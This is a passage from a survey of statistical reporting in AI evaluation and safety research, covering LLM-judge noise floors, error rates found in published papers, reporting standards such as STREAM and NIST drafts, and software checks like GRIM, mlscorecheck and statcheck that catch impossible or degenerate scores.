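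Error bars seem to be more common in papers that use an LLM judge to compare systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sampled 320 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found 227 that made such a comparison. According to a language model that coded the papers, 45.8% reported some measure of uncertainty, 70.0% gave the number of test items and 19.8% stated whether they had repeated the evaluation. A person who coded 30 papers without seeing the model's answers agreed with it 88% of the time. (The caption of the results table has 92 papers instead of 227, but 45.8% isn't a possible share of 92.)

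The gap between 45.8% and 16.0% doesn't show that reporting has improved, because the two reviews used different methods. Anand counted a standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty and looked for papers that compare systems, while Bean and colleagues looked for papers that introduce benchmarks.

Test settings are missing even more often. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. The data came from a shared repository, so some settings missing there may appear in the original reports.

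*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) covers 18,574 records of papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. Among full texts on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

Gringras and Salahshoor stress that they don't know whether the missing details would have changed any result. The same caution applies to the other reviews, because a result may be correct even when an omission stops readers from checking it. In Anand's sample, 64.3% of papers gave both the judge and the number of items, the minimum needed to estimate how precise the comparison was. For the other 35.7%, readers would have to ask the authors for the missing information.

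### Wrong numbers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 randomly chosen papers from the AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid proofs and text that contradicts a table. A second pass removed likely false alarms and marked the mistakes that might be serious. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

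The team reviewed 316 mistakes that the checker had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. Many of the false alarms came from errors in converting the papers to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting formula as wrong. To measure recall, the team planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had co-authored, and the checker found 60.0% of the planted mistakes.

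If both rates hold for the whole sample, the true average is 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because all 60 papers in the precision test contained at least one mistake that the checker had marked as potentially serious, and because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

The number of flagged mistakes rose at all three venues:

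| Venue | Flagged mistakes per paper, first period | Flagged mistakes per paper, 2025 | Papers with a potentially serious mistake, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

Longer appendices don't fully explain the rise, because it also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. But authors may now fit more formulas and results into ten pages, so the trend doesn't prove that they have become less careful.

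Across all three venues, about 27% of papers had at least one mistake that the checker marked as potentially serious. These mistakes include an error that invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results and a dataset size overstated a hundredfold, which might only confuse readers. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the human reviewers marked 86 as serious and the checker marked 76, with 62 in common. Bianchi and colleagues advise caution about the exact counts and say that most of the mistakes don't change a paper's main conclusions.

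The study gives little idea of how often summary statistics are wrong. Only 9.3% of the flagged mistakes, about 0.4 per paper, were in tables or figures, and some of those were in captions. The study can't provide a rate for degenerate statistics because the team told the checker to ignore experimental design choices. A precision of 100% on a harmful-only test set is correctly calculated, so there is no error for the checker to flag. Nobody seems to have counted degenerate statistics across safety papers.

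### Gains smaller than the noise

A correct number can still be too imprecise to support a ranking. Anand estimated how often this happens when an LLM judge scores each answer. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt setups each) on a scale from 0 to 5, and scored every answer three times. From these scores, Anand calculated a noise floor, which is the smallest gap between two systems that would be statistically significant:

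- noise floor = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)
- error variance = *a* / items + *b* / judges + *c* / (items × judges) + *d* / (items × judges × runs)

The term *a* measures how much the systems' relative scores vary from item to item, and *b* measures how much they vary from judge to judge. The term *c* covers disagreements specific to one system, item and judge, and *d* covers variation between repeated runs. Adding items shrinks every term except *b* / judges, because a judge that favors one model's style will repeat that bias on every new item.

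At each benchmark's usual number of items, the floors ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Anand then collected 157 improvements that published papers claimed on LLM-judged tests. The 60 improvements on scales that convert to 0–5 had a median gain of 0.28 points, below every measured floor.

The best evidence comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended items, because 17 of the 60 claims used it and can be compared with its own floor. The median gain was 0.17 points, and all 17 gains were below the floor of 0.54.

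Of all 60 claims, between 60% and 73% fell below the floor, depending on which public benchmark's floor Anand applied. Anand treats these shares as an upper bound. Most of the claims came from one-off tests whose floors nobody has measured, and published tests often have more items than the 30 in the main experiment. The experiment also used general-purpose scoring instructions, which separated systems less well than MT-Bench's own instructions did.

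The floors may be too high for many of these papers for two further reasons. First, the nine judges included an old model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current judges, the published variances imply a floor of about 0.4 for MT-Bench instead of 0.54, if the other terms stay the same. Second, the formula treats the two systems as unrelated, but many papers compare a model with an improved version of itself. A judge that scores one version higher for its style will probably do the same for the other, and the effect cancels out in the comparison.

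Even if the noise floor were 0.4, the score difference in a typical MT-Bench claim would be well below it. Such a claim may still be true, but the paper's evidence doesn't rule out that the ranking would reverse with another judge or another set of items.

Win rates, which measure how often a judge prefers one system's answer to another's, have the same problem. Anand found 53 claimed gains in win rate, with a median of 7.0 percentage points. Of these, 70% were below the noise floor with one judge and 51% with two. A system also won 8.6 points more often when its answer came first, so a paper that always put its own system first could produce the median gain from order alone. Only 15.9% of the papers in the audit controlled for order.

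Anand also suggests that better-documented claims hold up better, but the difference is not statistically significant. Among papers that reported both the judge and the number of items, 14 of 35 claims (40%) exceeded the floor, against 6 of 25 (24%) in the other papers. The 95% interval for that 16-point difference runs from about −7 to 39 points.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, examined the precision of their own benchmark, which ranks 39 models on tasks from the German public sector. They calculated each model's score with all their datasets and again with only the public ones:

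| | Summarisation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Score changes that were not significant | 9 of 39 (23%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Models that moved five or more places | 12 of 39 (31%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Neighbouring ranks with separate 95% intervals, all datasets | 7 of 38 (18.4%) | 2 of 38 (5.3%) |
| Models in the top group, including the leader, all datasets | 1 | 16 |

Most of the score changes were too large to be sampling noise, so the choice of datasets affected the results. Most neighbouring models scored too close together to separate. On a third task, topic extraction, only 2.6% of neighbouring ranks had intervals that didn't overlap. These shares are somewhat too low because Dalerci and colleagues checked for overlapping intervals instead of making paired comparisons.

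The method of averaging also affected how many models seemed tied. Dalerci and colleagues give each dataset equal weight, even though one has only 40 items. Weighting the datasets by size instead would shrink the top group in question answering from 16 models to 4. They kept equal weights because the small datasets are closest to public-sector work.

Results can also change when someone else runs the test. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations had reported the same metric, their figures differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Those cases may be unusual, because 98.2% of model and benchmark combinations had results from only one party. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, warn that whether one model appears safer than another can depend on test settings that benchmark papers don't fully specify.

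### Reversed conclusions

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that independent replications are uncommon in AI and that researchers have little incentive to try to break published results. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* proposed a team to repeat safety experiments, on the grounds that nobody had systematically verified empirical safety papers. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies that describe AI misalignment in human terms need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

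The researcher zroe1 wrote on the forum LessWrong that they had difficulty replicating several well-received safety papers. They described one as "mostly false" and said its statistics looked good only because of a very specific evaluation setup. This account is anecdotal, and the post doesn't name the papers, so nobody else can check it.

The closest figure to an error rate comes from research on language models in general. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies. The attempt did not fully reproduce any of the studies that could be run. Full reproduction is a strict standard, and a result can fall short of it without affecting the paper's conclusion.

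A failed replication can also be the replicator's fault. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), an AI agent called Faraday failed to replicate several results its developers were confident in, so they don't treat any of its failures as evidence against the original papers.

Social science has better data because a US-funded project called SCORE checked the results of thousands of papers. Science Friday reports that researchers could replicate only half of the papers they analysed from economics, education and psychology. When the SCORE team had to write its own code to analyse the data, it got exactly the same results less than half the time, according to The New York Times (2026). Neither figure measures how often conclusions were reversed, and AI safety could be better or worse. But SCORE shows that a field can measure how often its results hold up if someone funds the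 work.

A few teams have reported reversals in their own work. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, reports that fixing a bug changed its numbers only modestly but reversed its central conclusion. The team kept the old tables to show readers that a bug, not a change of mind, caused the revision. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, one result no longer held after the team corrected for clustering.

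The table below compares these two cases with ten from earlier sections:

| Case | Number | Ranking | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ bias scores of zero from models that weren't answering | Unchanged | Not at issue | Withdrawn, because the zeros weren't progress |
| Answering "unsafe" every time on R-Judge | Unchanged | Constant answer beats 5 of 21 models | Weaker for those 5 models |
| Fable 5's refusals on GPQA Diamond | 93.18% or 55.56% | 2nd or 94th | Its science ability isn't in doubt |
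| Harmful-only sets in WildGuard's average F1 | Lead over Aegis-Guard-P falls from 6.1 to 0.6 points | The two Llama Guards swap places | WildGuard still leads |
| Invalid replies on InjecAgent | Llama-3.1-8B's 31.9% could be 12.3% to 73.7% | Some pairs of models could swap | Unchanged |
| Disputed answers under one encoded attack | Unsafe rate of 9.7% or 18.7% | Not at issue | Overall rate barely changes |
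| A constant answer on PreAct-Bench | Unchanged | Beats four models | Claim about reasoning unsupported for one model |
| GPT-2's indirect-object circuit | 87%, or much higher with another average | Not at issue | Narrower, and still disputed |
| Phone agents without AutoGLM | Correlation rises from 0.24 to 0.71 | Not at issue | Weaker |
| Trade-off across seven models, then 18 | Correlation goes from −0.64 to +0.02 | Not at issue | Trade-off disappears |
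| Bug in the study of images and text | Modest change | Comparison reverses | Reversed |
| Clustering in the code-review study | Wider error bar | Not at issue | Result withdrawn |

The size of a numerical change does not reliably indicate how much it affects the conclusion. Fable 5's score fell by almost 38 points, but the drop gave no reason to doubt its knowledge of science, while a modest correction reversed the central finding of the study of images and text.

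Four of the 12 cases ended with a conclusion that was reversed, withdrawn or no longer supported. This fraction isn't an estimate of how often faulty statistics change conclusions in safety papers generally, because people are more likely to write about an error that overturned a conclusion than about one that moved an average by a point. Suppose 1,000 papers contain a faulty statistic, and the fault reverses the conclusion in 20 of them. If half of those reversals become known but only 2% of the other faults do, the known cases will include about 10 reversals and 20 others. A third of the known cases would be reversals, although only 20 of the 1,000 faults reversed a conclusion.

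The known cases can also understate how often errors occur. Outsiders can often re-analyse a paper only if the results for each item are public, and papers without those data may contain more errors. Careful teams found several of the errors in the table by checking their own work, and errors by less careful teams don't get recorded this way.

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* compares looking for bad papers to looking for haunted houses, because people who set out to find them always will. Its author expects most replications to confirm the original paper with at most two very minor issues. This is a guess, though by someone who was planning to do the replications and who argues that influential papers are rarely plainly wrong.

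A reliable estimate would need a random sample of safety papers and a definition of a changed conclusion, fixed in advance. The sample wouldn't have to be large. If re-analysis of 59 papers changed no conclusions, the rate would be below 5% with 95% confidence. If it changed the conclusions of 10 papers out of 200, the rate would be between about 3% and 9%. zroe1 estimates that a junior researcher can check how solid a paper's results are in 10 to 25 hours, so 59 papers would take one person roughly four to nine months.

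## What a report should state

Re-analysing a safety paper would take less time if it included the counts behind its statistics. Several groups have written rules about what an evaluation report should contain. Most of these rules are voluntary, and their requirements for summary statistics differ a lot.

### STREAM

The most detailed rules cover tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for the reports that AI companies publish with new models. A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting its stricter version. These criteria matter most for summary statistics:

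| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of statistic | The most suitable statistics, such as the mean or maximum | A brief reason for choosing them |
| Uncertainty | "An appropriate measure of statistical uncertainty", with the level of any confidence interval | The number of runs |
| Test size | The number of items the model was tested on | For a shortened test, the original size and how the items were chosen |
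| Refusals | Which safeguards were switched on | How far refusals affected the test, such as the number of items refused |
| Comparison | Human scores, or a reason for omitting them and another comparison | Error bars on the human scores, or a case for the other comparison |
| Automated grader | Whether anyone checked it against people or another grader | A statistic for how well they agreed |

McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative statistics in most cases. The maximum makes sense for evaluating dangerous capabilities, since one dangerous answer may be enough to do harm, but it tends to rise with the number of runs. In one of their invented examples, a model has a mean score of 47.3% and a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If the standard deviation measures the spread between runs and the scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs would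 average about 54% and the best of ten about 60%. A report has to state the number of runs only for full credit, so it can meet the minimum with a maximum that readers can't interpret.

The same example reports a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, based on ten runs. The spread between runs alone would give 42.2% to 52.4%, so the interval seems to leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A later example reports the same mean and interval for five runs, although fewer runs should give a wider interval. McCaslin and colleagues let evaluators choose the method, so a company could follow these examples, get full marks and still report an error bar too narrow for a claim about questions in general.

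### Checklists and cards

Conference rules are better on this point. The NeurIPS conference introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and the current version includes the questions mentioned earlier about what error bars capture and which measure they show. Authors have to complete it when they submit a paper, so it has more force than a voluntary standard. But a paper can have well-labelled error bars and still leave out how many items were harmful.

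Other proposals put the main facts about a model's results on a short card. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and proposes a card that lists each benchmark with its metric, score and prompting method, partly to make missing information easy to see. The template has no place for an uncertainty interval, class counts or exclusions. Its card for OLMo-2, an open model, gives a safety score of 80.6 with "N.A" as the metric. From that row alone, a reader can't tell whether 80.6 is a refusal rate, an accuracy or an average of several tests.

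For Evaluation Cards, a separate project with a similar name, Reuel and colleagues wrote software that collects published results, about 102,000 so far, and shows readers what is missing. Evaluators don't have to fill in another form. The software also records exactly what each score refers to. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as listed by Artificial Analysis.

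The software's four kinds of signal cover missing test settings, incomplete documentation, who reported a result, and differences between setups or between reported scores. The last kind might have drawn attention to Fable 5's two very different GPQA Diamond scores if different organisations had reported them. None covers the balance of harmful and benign items.

Recipe cards are for training methods. Choi and colleagues, who trained 59 models for each combination of base model and data, designed the card for people who will train a new model with a published method. It states:

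- the score a trained model has to reach, and the failure rate the user will tolerate
- who chose those two numbers
- how many training runs there were, including discarded ones, and how many failed
- an upper bound on the failure rate

If the upper bound on the failure rate is higher than the tolerated rate, the card has to label the claim "not established". Twenty runs without a failure give an upper bound of 13.9%, so the claim would get that label at a tolerance of 5%. This rule is stricter than requiring an interval, because an author can report a wide interval and then ignore it.

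### What official texts require

An appendix to the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice "requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity ...", according to guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Internal validity means the result isn't an artefact of how the evaluators ran the test, and external validity means it carries over to real conditions.

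The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding law. Dhar and colleagues note that its Article 55 requires model evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

A degenerate statistic can fully meet one of these broad requirements. A precision of 100% on a harmful-only test set is reproducible, because anyone who repeats the test will get the same result as long as the monitor flags something. The figure would lack external validity if a company used it to predict false alarms in deployment, but someone would still have to notice that the test set had no benign items.

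In January 2026, the US agency NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark evaluations. NIST's notice for the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the aim as "voluntary adoption", so the draft isn't binding. Comments closed on 31 March, and in early December NIST's list of announcements showed no final version.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), one of the draft's practices covers statistical analysis and quantifying uncertainty. Under another, evaluators should "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Item-level results would let readers recalculate almost every statistic discussed so far, but the draft is voluntary, and even evaluators who follow it need only consider reporting them.

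The draft separates variation between runs from variation between test items, and warns that an analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and test environment. The Princeton University researchers, who ran each task five times in their own tests, want it to go further and recommend reporting how much results vary between runs of the same task, along with the worst outcomes. If two agents have the same accuracy, one might always fail the same tasks, so that a developer can fix those failures, while the other fails unpredictably.

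In a statistical companion, AI 800-3, NIST also encourages evaluators to choose an explicit statistical model. It illustrated this approach with results from 22 models on three benchmarks. In November 2026, NIST asked in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comments on another draft, about measuring how much advanced AI improves what people can do. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

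### Which rule would expose which fault

| Fault | Rule that would expose it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precision from a harmful-only set | None directly; item-level results under the NIST draft would | A report can give the total number of items without the number in each class |
| No constant baseline | None directly; readers could calculate it from item-level results | A human baseline satisfies STREAM |
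| Dropped refusals | STREAM, at full credit | Unreadable outputs, technical errors and missing files also drop out |
| Average logit gap that hides wrong-way prompts | None directly; item-level results would | STREAM encourages a plot of the full distribution but doesn't require it |
| Missing interval | STREAM's minimum and the NeurIPS checklist | The interval may cover only some of the variation |
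| Training method that sometimes fails | Recipe cards | The failure rate may differ on new data |

None of these rules seems to require a constant baseline. Several ask for a comparison, but mostly with people or other models. The International Network's guidance, for instance, recommends baselines so that readers can judge whether a score of 10% is strong or poor, and gives human performance as its example. On R-Judge, a human score wouldn't have revealed that always giving the same answer beats some of the models.

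A rule that requires confidence intervals can even make a degenerate statistic look better. On the 50 harmful transcripts alone, the example monitor's precision is guaranteed to be 100%, but reporting it with its 95% Wilson interval of 88.6% to 100% would satisfy the rule and make it look like a careful measurement.

The rules also omit some finer choices that changed results in earlier sections. An author could follow every rule without saying whether a faithfulness score is a ratio of means or a mean of ratios, or while using the better of a guard's two modes on each benchmark. STREAM's requirement to justify the choice of statistic might reveal such choices, but only if the author already sees the problem.

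### Whether authors follow the rules

Besides the missing test settings described earlier, Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation their system looks for. They also say that documentation that evaluators fill in by hand has never been widely adopted. Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, although most of the review period came after NeurIPS introduced its checklist.

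None of this shows whether a checklist changes practice. Bean and colleagues looked at several conferences together, and reporting might have been worse without the checklist. A proper test would compare similar papers with and without the checklist, or papers from one conference just before and just after it introduced the checklist.

A survey by Choi and colleagues suggests that training settings are reported more often when software fills them in. They examined the model cards of 300 fine-tuned language models, the 100 most downloaded and 200 drawn at random from the rest of the top 5,000. Of the randomly chosen models, 198 had a card, and 129 of those cards (65%) listed the training settings. But 100 of the 198 cards used a template in which the training software fills in the settings automatically. If every card with the template listed the settings, only 29 of the other 98 (30%) did.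 The same calculation for the most downloaded models gives 17 of 82 (21%).

The template doesn't include results from more than one training run, and only three cards in the whole survey did. None included how often training failed. People who use the template may differ from people who don't in ways that affect what they report, but the survey suggests that authors are much more likely to report something when software does it for them.

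Automatic reporting can also fill in fields without adding much useful information. More than half of the randomly chosen cards listed a random seed, and 84% of those seeds were 42, the software's default. Listing the seed helps someone repeat that exact run, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with another seed.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent box-ticking by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they suggest asking whether someone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the test was developed. They also asked five people to score two company reports with a draft of the criteria, then clarified the wording. This should make the scores more consistent, but they say a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, as long as outsiders have the information to find the flaws.

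### What the rules cost

Repeated runs are the main expense. Running every task five times costs about five times as much as running it once, and Choi and colleagues needed 2,124 training runs to study 36 combinations of model and data. A small outside evaluator may not be able to afford repeated runs. The International Network advises balancing statistical power against the budget, and says it is still unclear whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

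Requiring every report to state the number of runs makes more sense than requiring the same number from everyone. A strict rule about repeated runs could do harm if it led evaluators to test fewer items or models. One run per item is enough to estimate an average rate, but claims about a particular request, rare failures or how reliably a training method works require more.

Security is a good reason to withhold some details. The questions in a biological weapons test could help an attacker, so full item-level results may be too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues let companies leave out sensitive details without losing points if the companies share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body provides a statement for the report.

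Security is a much weaker reason to withhold counts. Nobody can learn how to grow a pathogen from the number of harmful items, benign items or false alarms. The number of missed attacks could encourage an attacker, but readers can already calculate it if a company publishes recall and the number of harmful items.

### A minimal results row

Most of the faults in yes/no tests would be visible if papers printed a few more numbers beside each result. The table below gives a minimal set of results for the monitor and its 1,000 transcripts. The last column gives the same entries for a test on the harmful transcripts only.

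| Entry | Full test | Harmful transcripts only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 50 | 50 |
| Benign items | 950 | 0 |
| Excluded or unreadable | 0 harmful, 0 benign | 0 harmful |
| Harmful items flagged (TP) and missed (FN) | 30 and 20 | 30 and 20 |
| Benign items flagged (FP) and left alone (TN) | 19 and 931 | 0 and 0 |
| Recall | 60.0% (46.2% to 72.4%) | 60.0% (46.2% to 72.4%) |
| Specificity | 98.0% (96.9% to 98.7%) | Undefined |
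| Precision | 61.2% (47.2% to 73.6%) | 100% (88.6% to 100%) |
| Constant baseline: flag everything | Recall 100%, specificity 0%, precision 5.0% | Recall 100%, precision 100% |
| Interval and method | 95% Wilson, items treated as independent | 95% Wilson, items treated as independent |
| Runs per item | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the monitor and the baseline both have perfect precision because there are no benign items. The monitor's 61.2% precision on the full test looks less impressive but is far above the baseline.

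Evaluators can fill in this row without new runs, because every entry comes from verdicts and labels they already have. Readers can use the four counts to calculate accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy or Matthews correlation, and to estimate precision at a different base rate. Authors can therefore choose any headline statistic, and readers can still check the others.

A report should list exclusions by class. In the earlier example, where ten of the missed harmful transcripts had no readable verdict, the row for harmful transcripts would show 30 flagged, 10 missed and 10 excluded, and a reader could calculate recall with or without the excluded transcripts. If the paper gave only the total, ten exclusions out of 1,000 would look too few to matter.

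The same row works for a refusal test, with refused requests in place of flagged transcripts. For a monitor that gives scores, the row should also state the threshold and whether the evaluators chose it before seeing the test results. If the 1,000 transcripts came from only 20 different tasks, the row should include that number, and the interval should be clustered by task. An average logit gap has no confusion matrix, so its row should instead give the number of prompts and the figures recommended earlier, such as the share of prompts where the gap moved as intended.

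## Checks that software can run on a published table

Simple arithmetic exposed several of the faults described in earlier sections, and a short program could have done that arithmetic. A program can find impossible numbers from the printed scores alone. To find degenerate scores, it also needs the number of harmful and benign items, and to test the difference between two models properly, it needs the result for each item.

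### Percentages that can't occur

A model tested on 40 items can't have a pass rate of 83.7%. If it passes 33 the rate is 82.5%, and if it passes 34 the rate is 85.0%. A program can check this by trying every possible count:

- a printed percentage is possible if some whole number *k* between 0 and *n* makes 100*k*/*n* round to it

Psychologists know this as the GRIM test, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers applied it to average ratings in 260 psychology articles. They could test only 71, of which 36 had at least one impossible average and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received it for nine. The data confirmed at least one reporting error in each of the nine, and three needed extensive corrections.

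The check gets weaker as the number of items grows. There are 1,001 percentages with one decimal place, and an evaluation with *n* items can produce at most *n* + 1 of them. A random misprint therefore has about a 4% chance of passing the check with 40 items and a 30% chance with 300. With 1,000 items or more, every such percentage is possible. Many sets of harmful prompts have 100 to 500 items, so the check is useful for them, but only if the paper reports a decimal place.

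A flagged figure isn't necessarily a mistake. The average of two runs on 40 items could be 67/80, or 83.75%, which becomes 83.7% if the software cuts off the last digit. Partial credit and averages over categories of different sizes can also trigger a flag. With ordinary rounding, leaving out a few items can't explain 83.7%, because the smallest test that can produce it has 43 items.

### Scores that can't come from one confusion matrix

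Most papers print several scores for the same test, and those scores constrain each other. Suppose a paper tests a monitor on 50 harmful and 50 benign items and reports a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.80. The recall means that the monitor caught 45 harmful items. It must then have raised exactly 11 false alarms, because 45/56 rounds to 0.80, while 45/55 and 45/57 round to 0.82 and 0.79. The monitor therefore judged 45 + 39 = 84 of the 100 items correctly, so a printed accuracy of 0.80 would be wrong.

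Some relationships hold even if the paper doesn't give the class counts:

- F1 lies between precision and recall
- accuracy lies between recall and specificity
- base rate = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − recall)

The last formula works because accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the share of items in each class. For the monitor with 1,000 transcripts, it gives (98.0 − 96.1) / (98.0 − 60.0), or 5%, which is correct. The result is less precise when recall and specificity are close, because rounding then matters more.

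*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) turned this reasoning into a general test. The user enters the number of positive and negative items and the printed scores. The program then searches for numbers of true positives and true negatives that reproduce every score after rounding. If none exist, the scores and the item counts can't all be right. The test covers 20 scores, including F1, balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation.

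The free package that runs the test, *mlscorecheck*, can detect small errors. Kovács and Fazekas (2023) give an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative items, an accuracy of 0.8464, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.4894. These scores are consistent, but changing the accuracy to 0.8474 or the number of positives to 110 makes them impossible.

The test can also reveal how a team ran an experiment. Fazekas and Kovács examined a paper on predicting premature birth from electrical signals, which reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a recall of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733. The formula above gives a base rate of about 48%, but only 38 of the 300 original records (13%) were positive. According to the paper, the team had created artificial records to bring the number of positives to 244, which would make the base rate 244/506, or 48%. So the team had probably tested the model on artificial records,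 some of them closely related to records in its training data.

Fazekas and Kovács confirmed this more rigorously. The paper had split the records into five parts and averaged the scores, and none of the 918 possible ways to distribute the original positives and negatives among those parts could have produced its results. Another team had already found the same flaw in 11 papers, but only by rebuilding all of those papers' methods.

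The largest application concerned programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The useful part of each photograph is a disc, and the area outside it makes up about 30% of the pixels. Counting those pixels as correctly identified background raises accuracy and specificity, much as adding maths problems to the benign half of a safety test would. In a review of 100 papers, about 30% of the scores were consistent with neither including nor excluding those pixels. The rest were each consistent with only one method, so the published rankings compared scores calculated in different ways.

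These tests can't produce a false alarm by chance, but they can if the user makes a wrong assumption about the experiment. One influential paper on skin cancer failed them because it averaged each score over both classes, weighted by class size, which makes recall identical to accuracy. Similar averaging probably explains the guard HazardAuditor's mismatched ATBench scores, discussed earlier, and a program would flag those scores immediately.

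Inconsistent results are also common in research on predicting software bugs. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, checked 2,456 results from 49 papers. They couldn't check 715 of them because the papers gave too little information, and 262 of the rest (about 15%) were inconsistent. The errors affected 16 of the 35 papers they could check. Their tool, an older one, can raise false alarms because it doesn't fully account for rounding and averaging, according to Fazekas and Kovács.

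A degenerate statistic passes all of these tests. When the example monitor is scored on only the 50 harmful transcripts, its precision is guaranteed to be 100%, yet all its scores are consistent with a single confusion matrix.

### P-values that don't match their tests

The program statcheck does a similar job for significance tests. It searches a paper's text for results in the standard format of psychology journals, recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom, and compares it with the printed one. For example, it would flag "*t*(28) = 2.20, *p* = .01", because the correct two-sided p-value is about .036. Shepperd and colleagues report that its developers ran it on about 250,000 p-values. Half of the papers these came from had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12% had one that might have changed a conclusion.

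Estimates of its own accuracy vary:

| Test of statcheck | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security user studies | 29 | 5 | 0 | 85% | 100% |
| Developers' data, reanalysed by Schmidt | 29 | 19 | about 27 | 60% | 52% |

The first row comes from *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020), which counted only results printed with a test statistic, degrees of freedom and a p-value. Its researchers converted eight unreadable papers into text by hand. Three of the five false alarms occurred because statcheck didn't recognise corrections for multiple comparisons. The second row comes from a postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016). Statcheck failed to recognise 435 of the 1,120 tests in that sample.

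*statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) adds that the program can't read most results in tables. It also cites a study in which reporting errors fell at journals that used statcheck during peer review, so even an imperfect checker may help. But safety papers rarely print results in the format statcheck requires, so the confusion-matrix tests are more useful for them.

### An alarm that didn't go off

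Given the number of items in each class, a program can flag single-class test sets and print the constant baseline beside every score. Many papers omit such a comparison. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, found that 39 of 97 studies reported no score with a fixed chance level, such as AUROC or Matthews correlation. They also cite an earlier review in which 16 of 33 studies had at least one result worse than guessing.

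The baseline has to be calculated for each test set. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a program that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, into critical, urgent and routine. Nobody has used it with patients. A version had to catch at least 95% of critical messages to be accepted. One version passed with 97.5%, but it also labelled 7,633 of the 7,793 urgent messages (97.9%) as critical, so it couldn't tell the two classes apart.

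Bayizere had written an automatic alarm for this kind of failure. It would go off if recall for critical messages was at least 0.9 and precision was below 0.5. The model's precision was 0.5337, so the alarm did not go off.

The test set had 8,962 critical and 7,793 urgent messages. A model that labelled all of them critical, and left the routine ones alone, would have a precision of:

- 8,962 / (8,962 + 7,793) = 0.5349

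The accepted model did slightly worse than that. Changing the fixed threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the right value depends on the mix of classes. Suppose a test had 1,000 critical and 9,000 urgent messages. A model that caught 950 of the critical messages and wrongly flagged 1,161 urgent ones would have a precision of 45% and set off the alarm, although always answering "critical" would have a precision of only 10%.

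Bayizere's new rule requires precision to exceed the calculated baseline by 10 percentage points. The 10 points are a placeholder because the number of false alarms a clinic can tolerate is a medical question. If the baseline is above 90%, no model can pass, and the program reports that the result can't be computed. The test messages were variations on only nine sentences, so they are weak evidence of how the model would perform on new messages. But the alarm's failure follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on how varied the messages were.

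### Recalculating from per-item results

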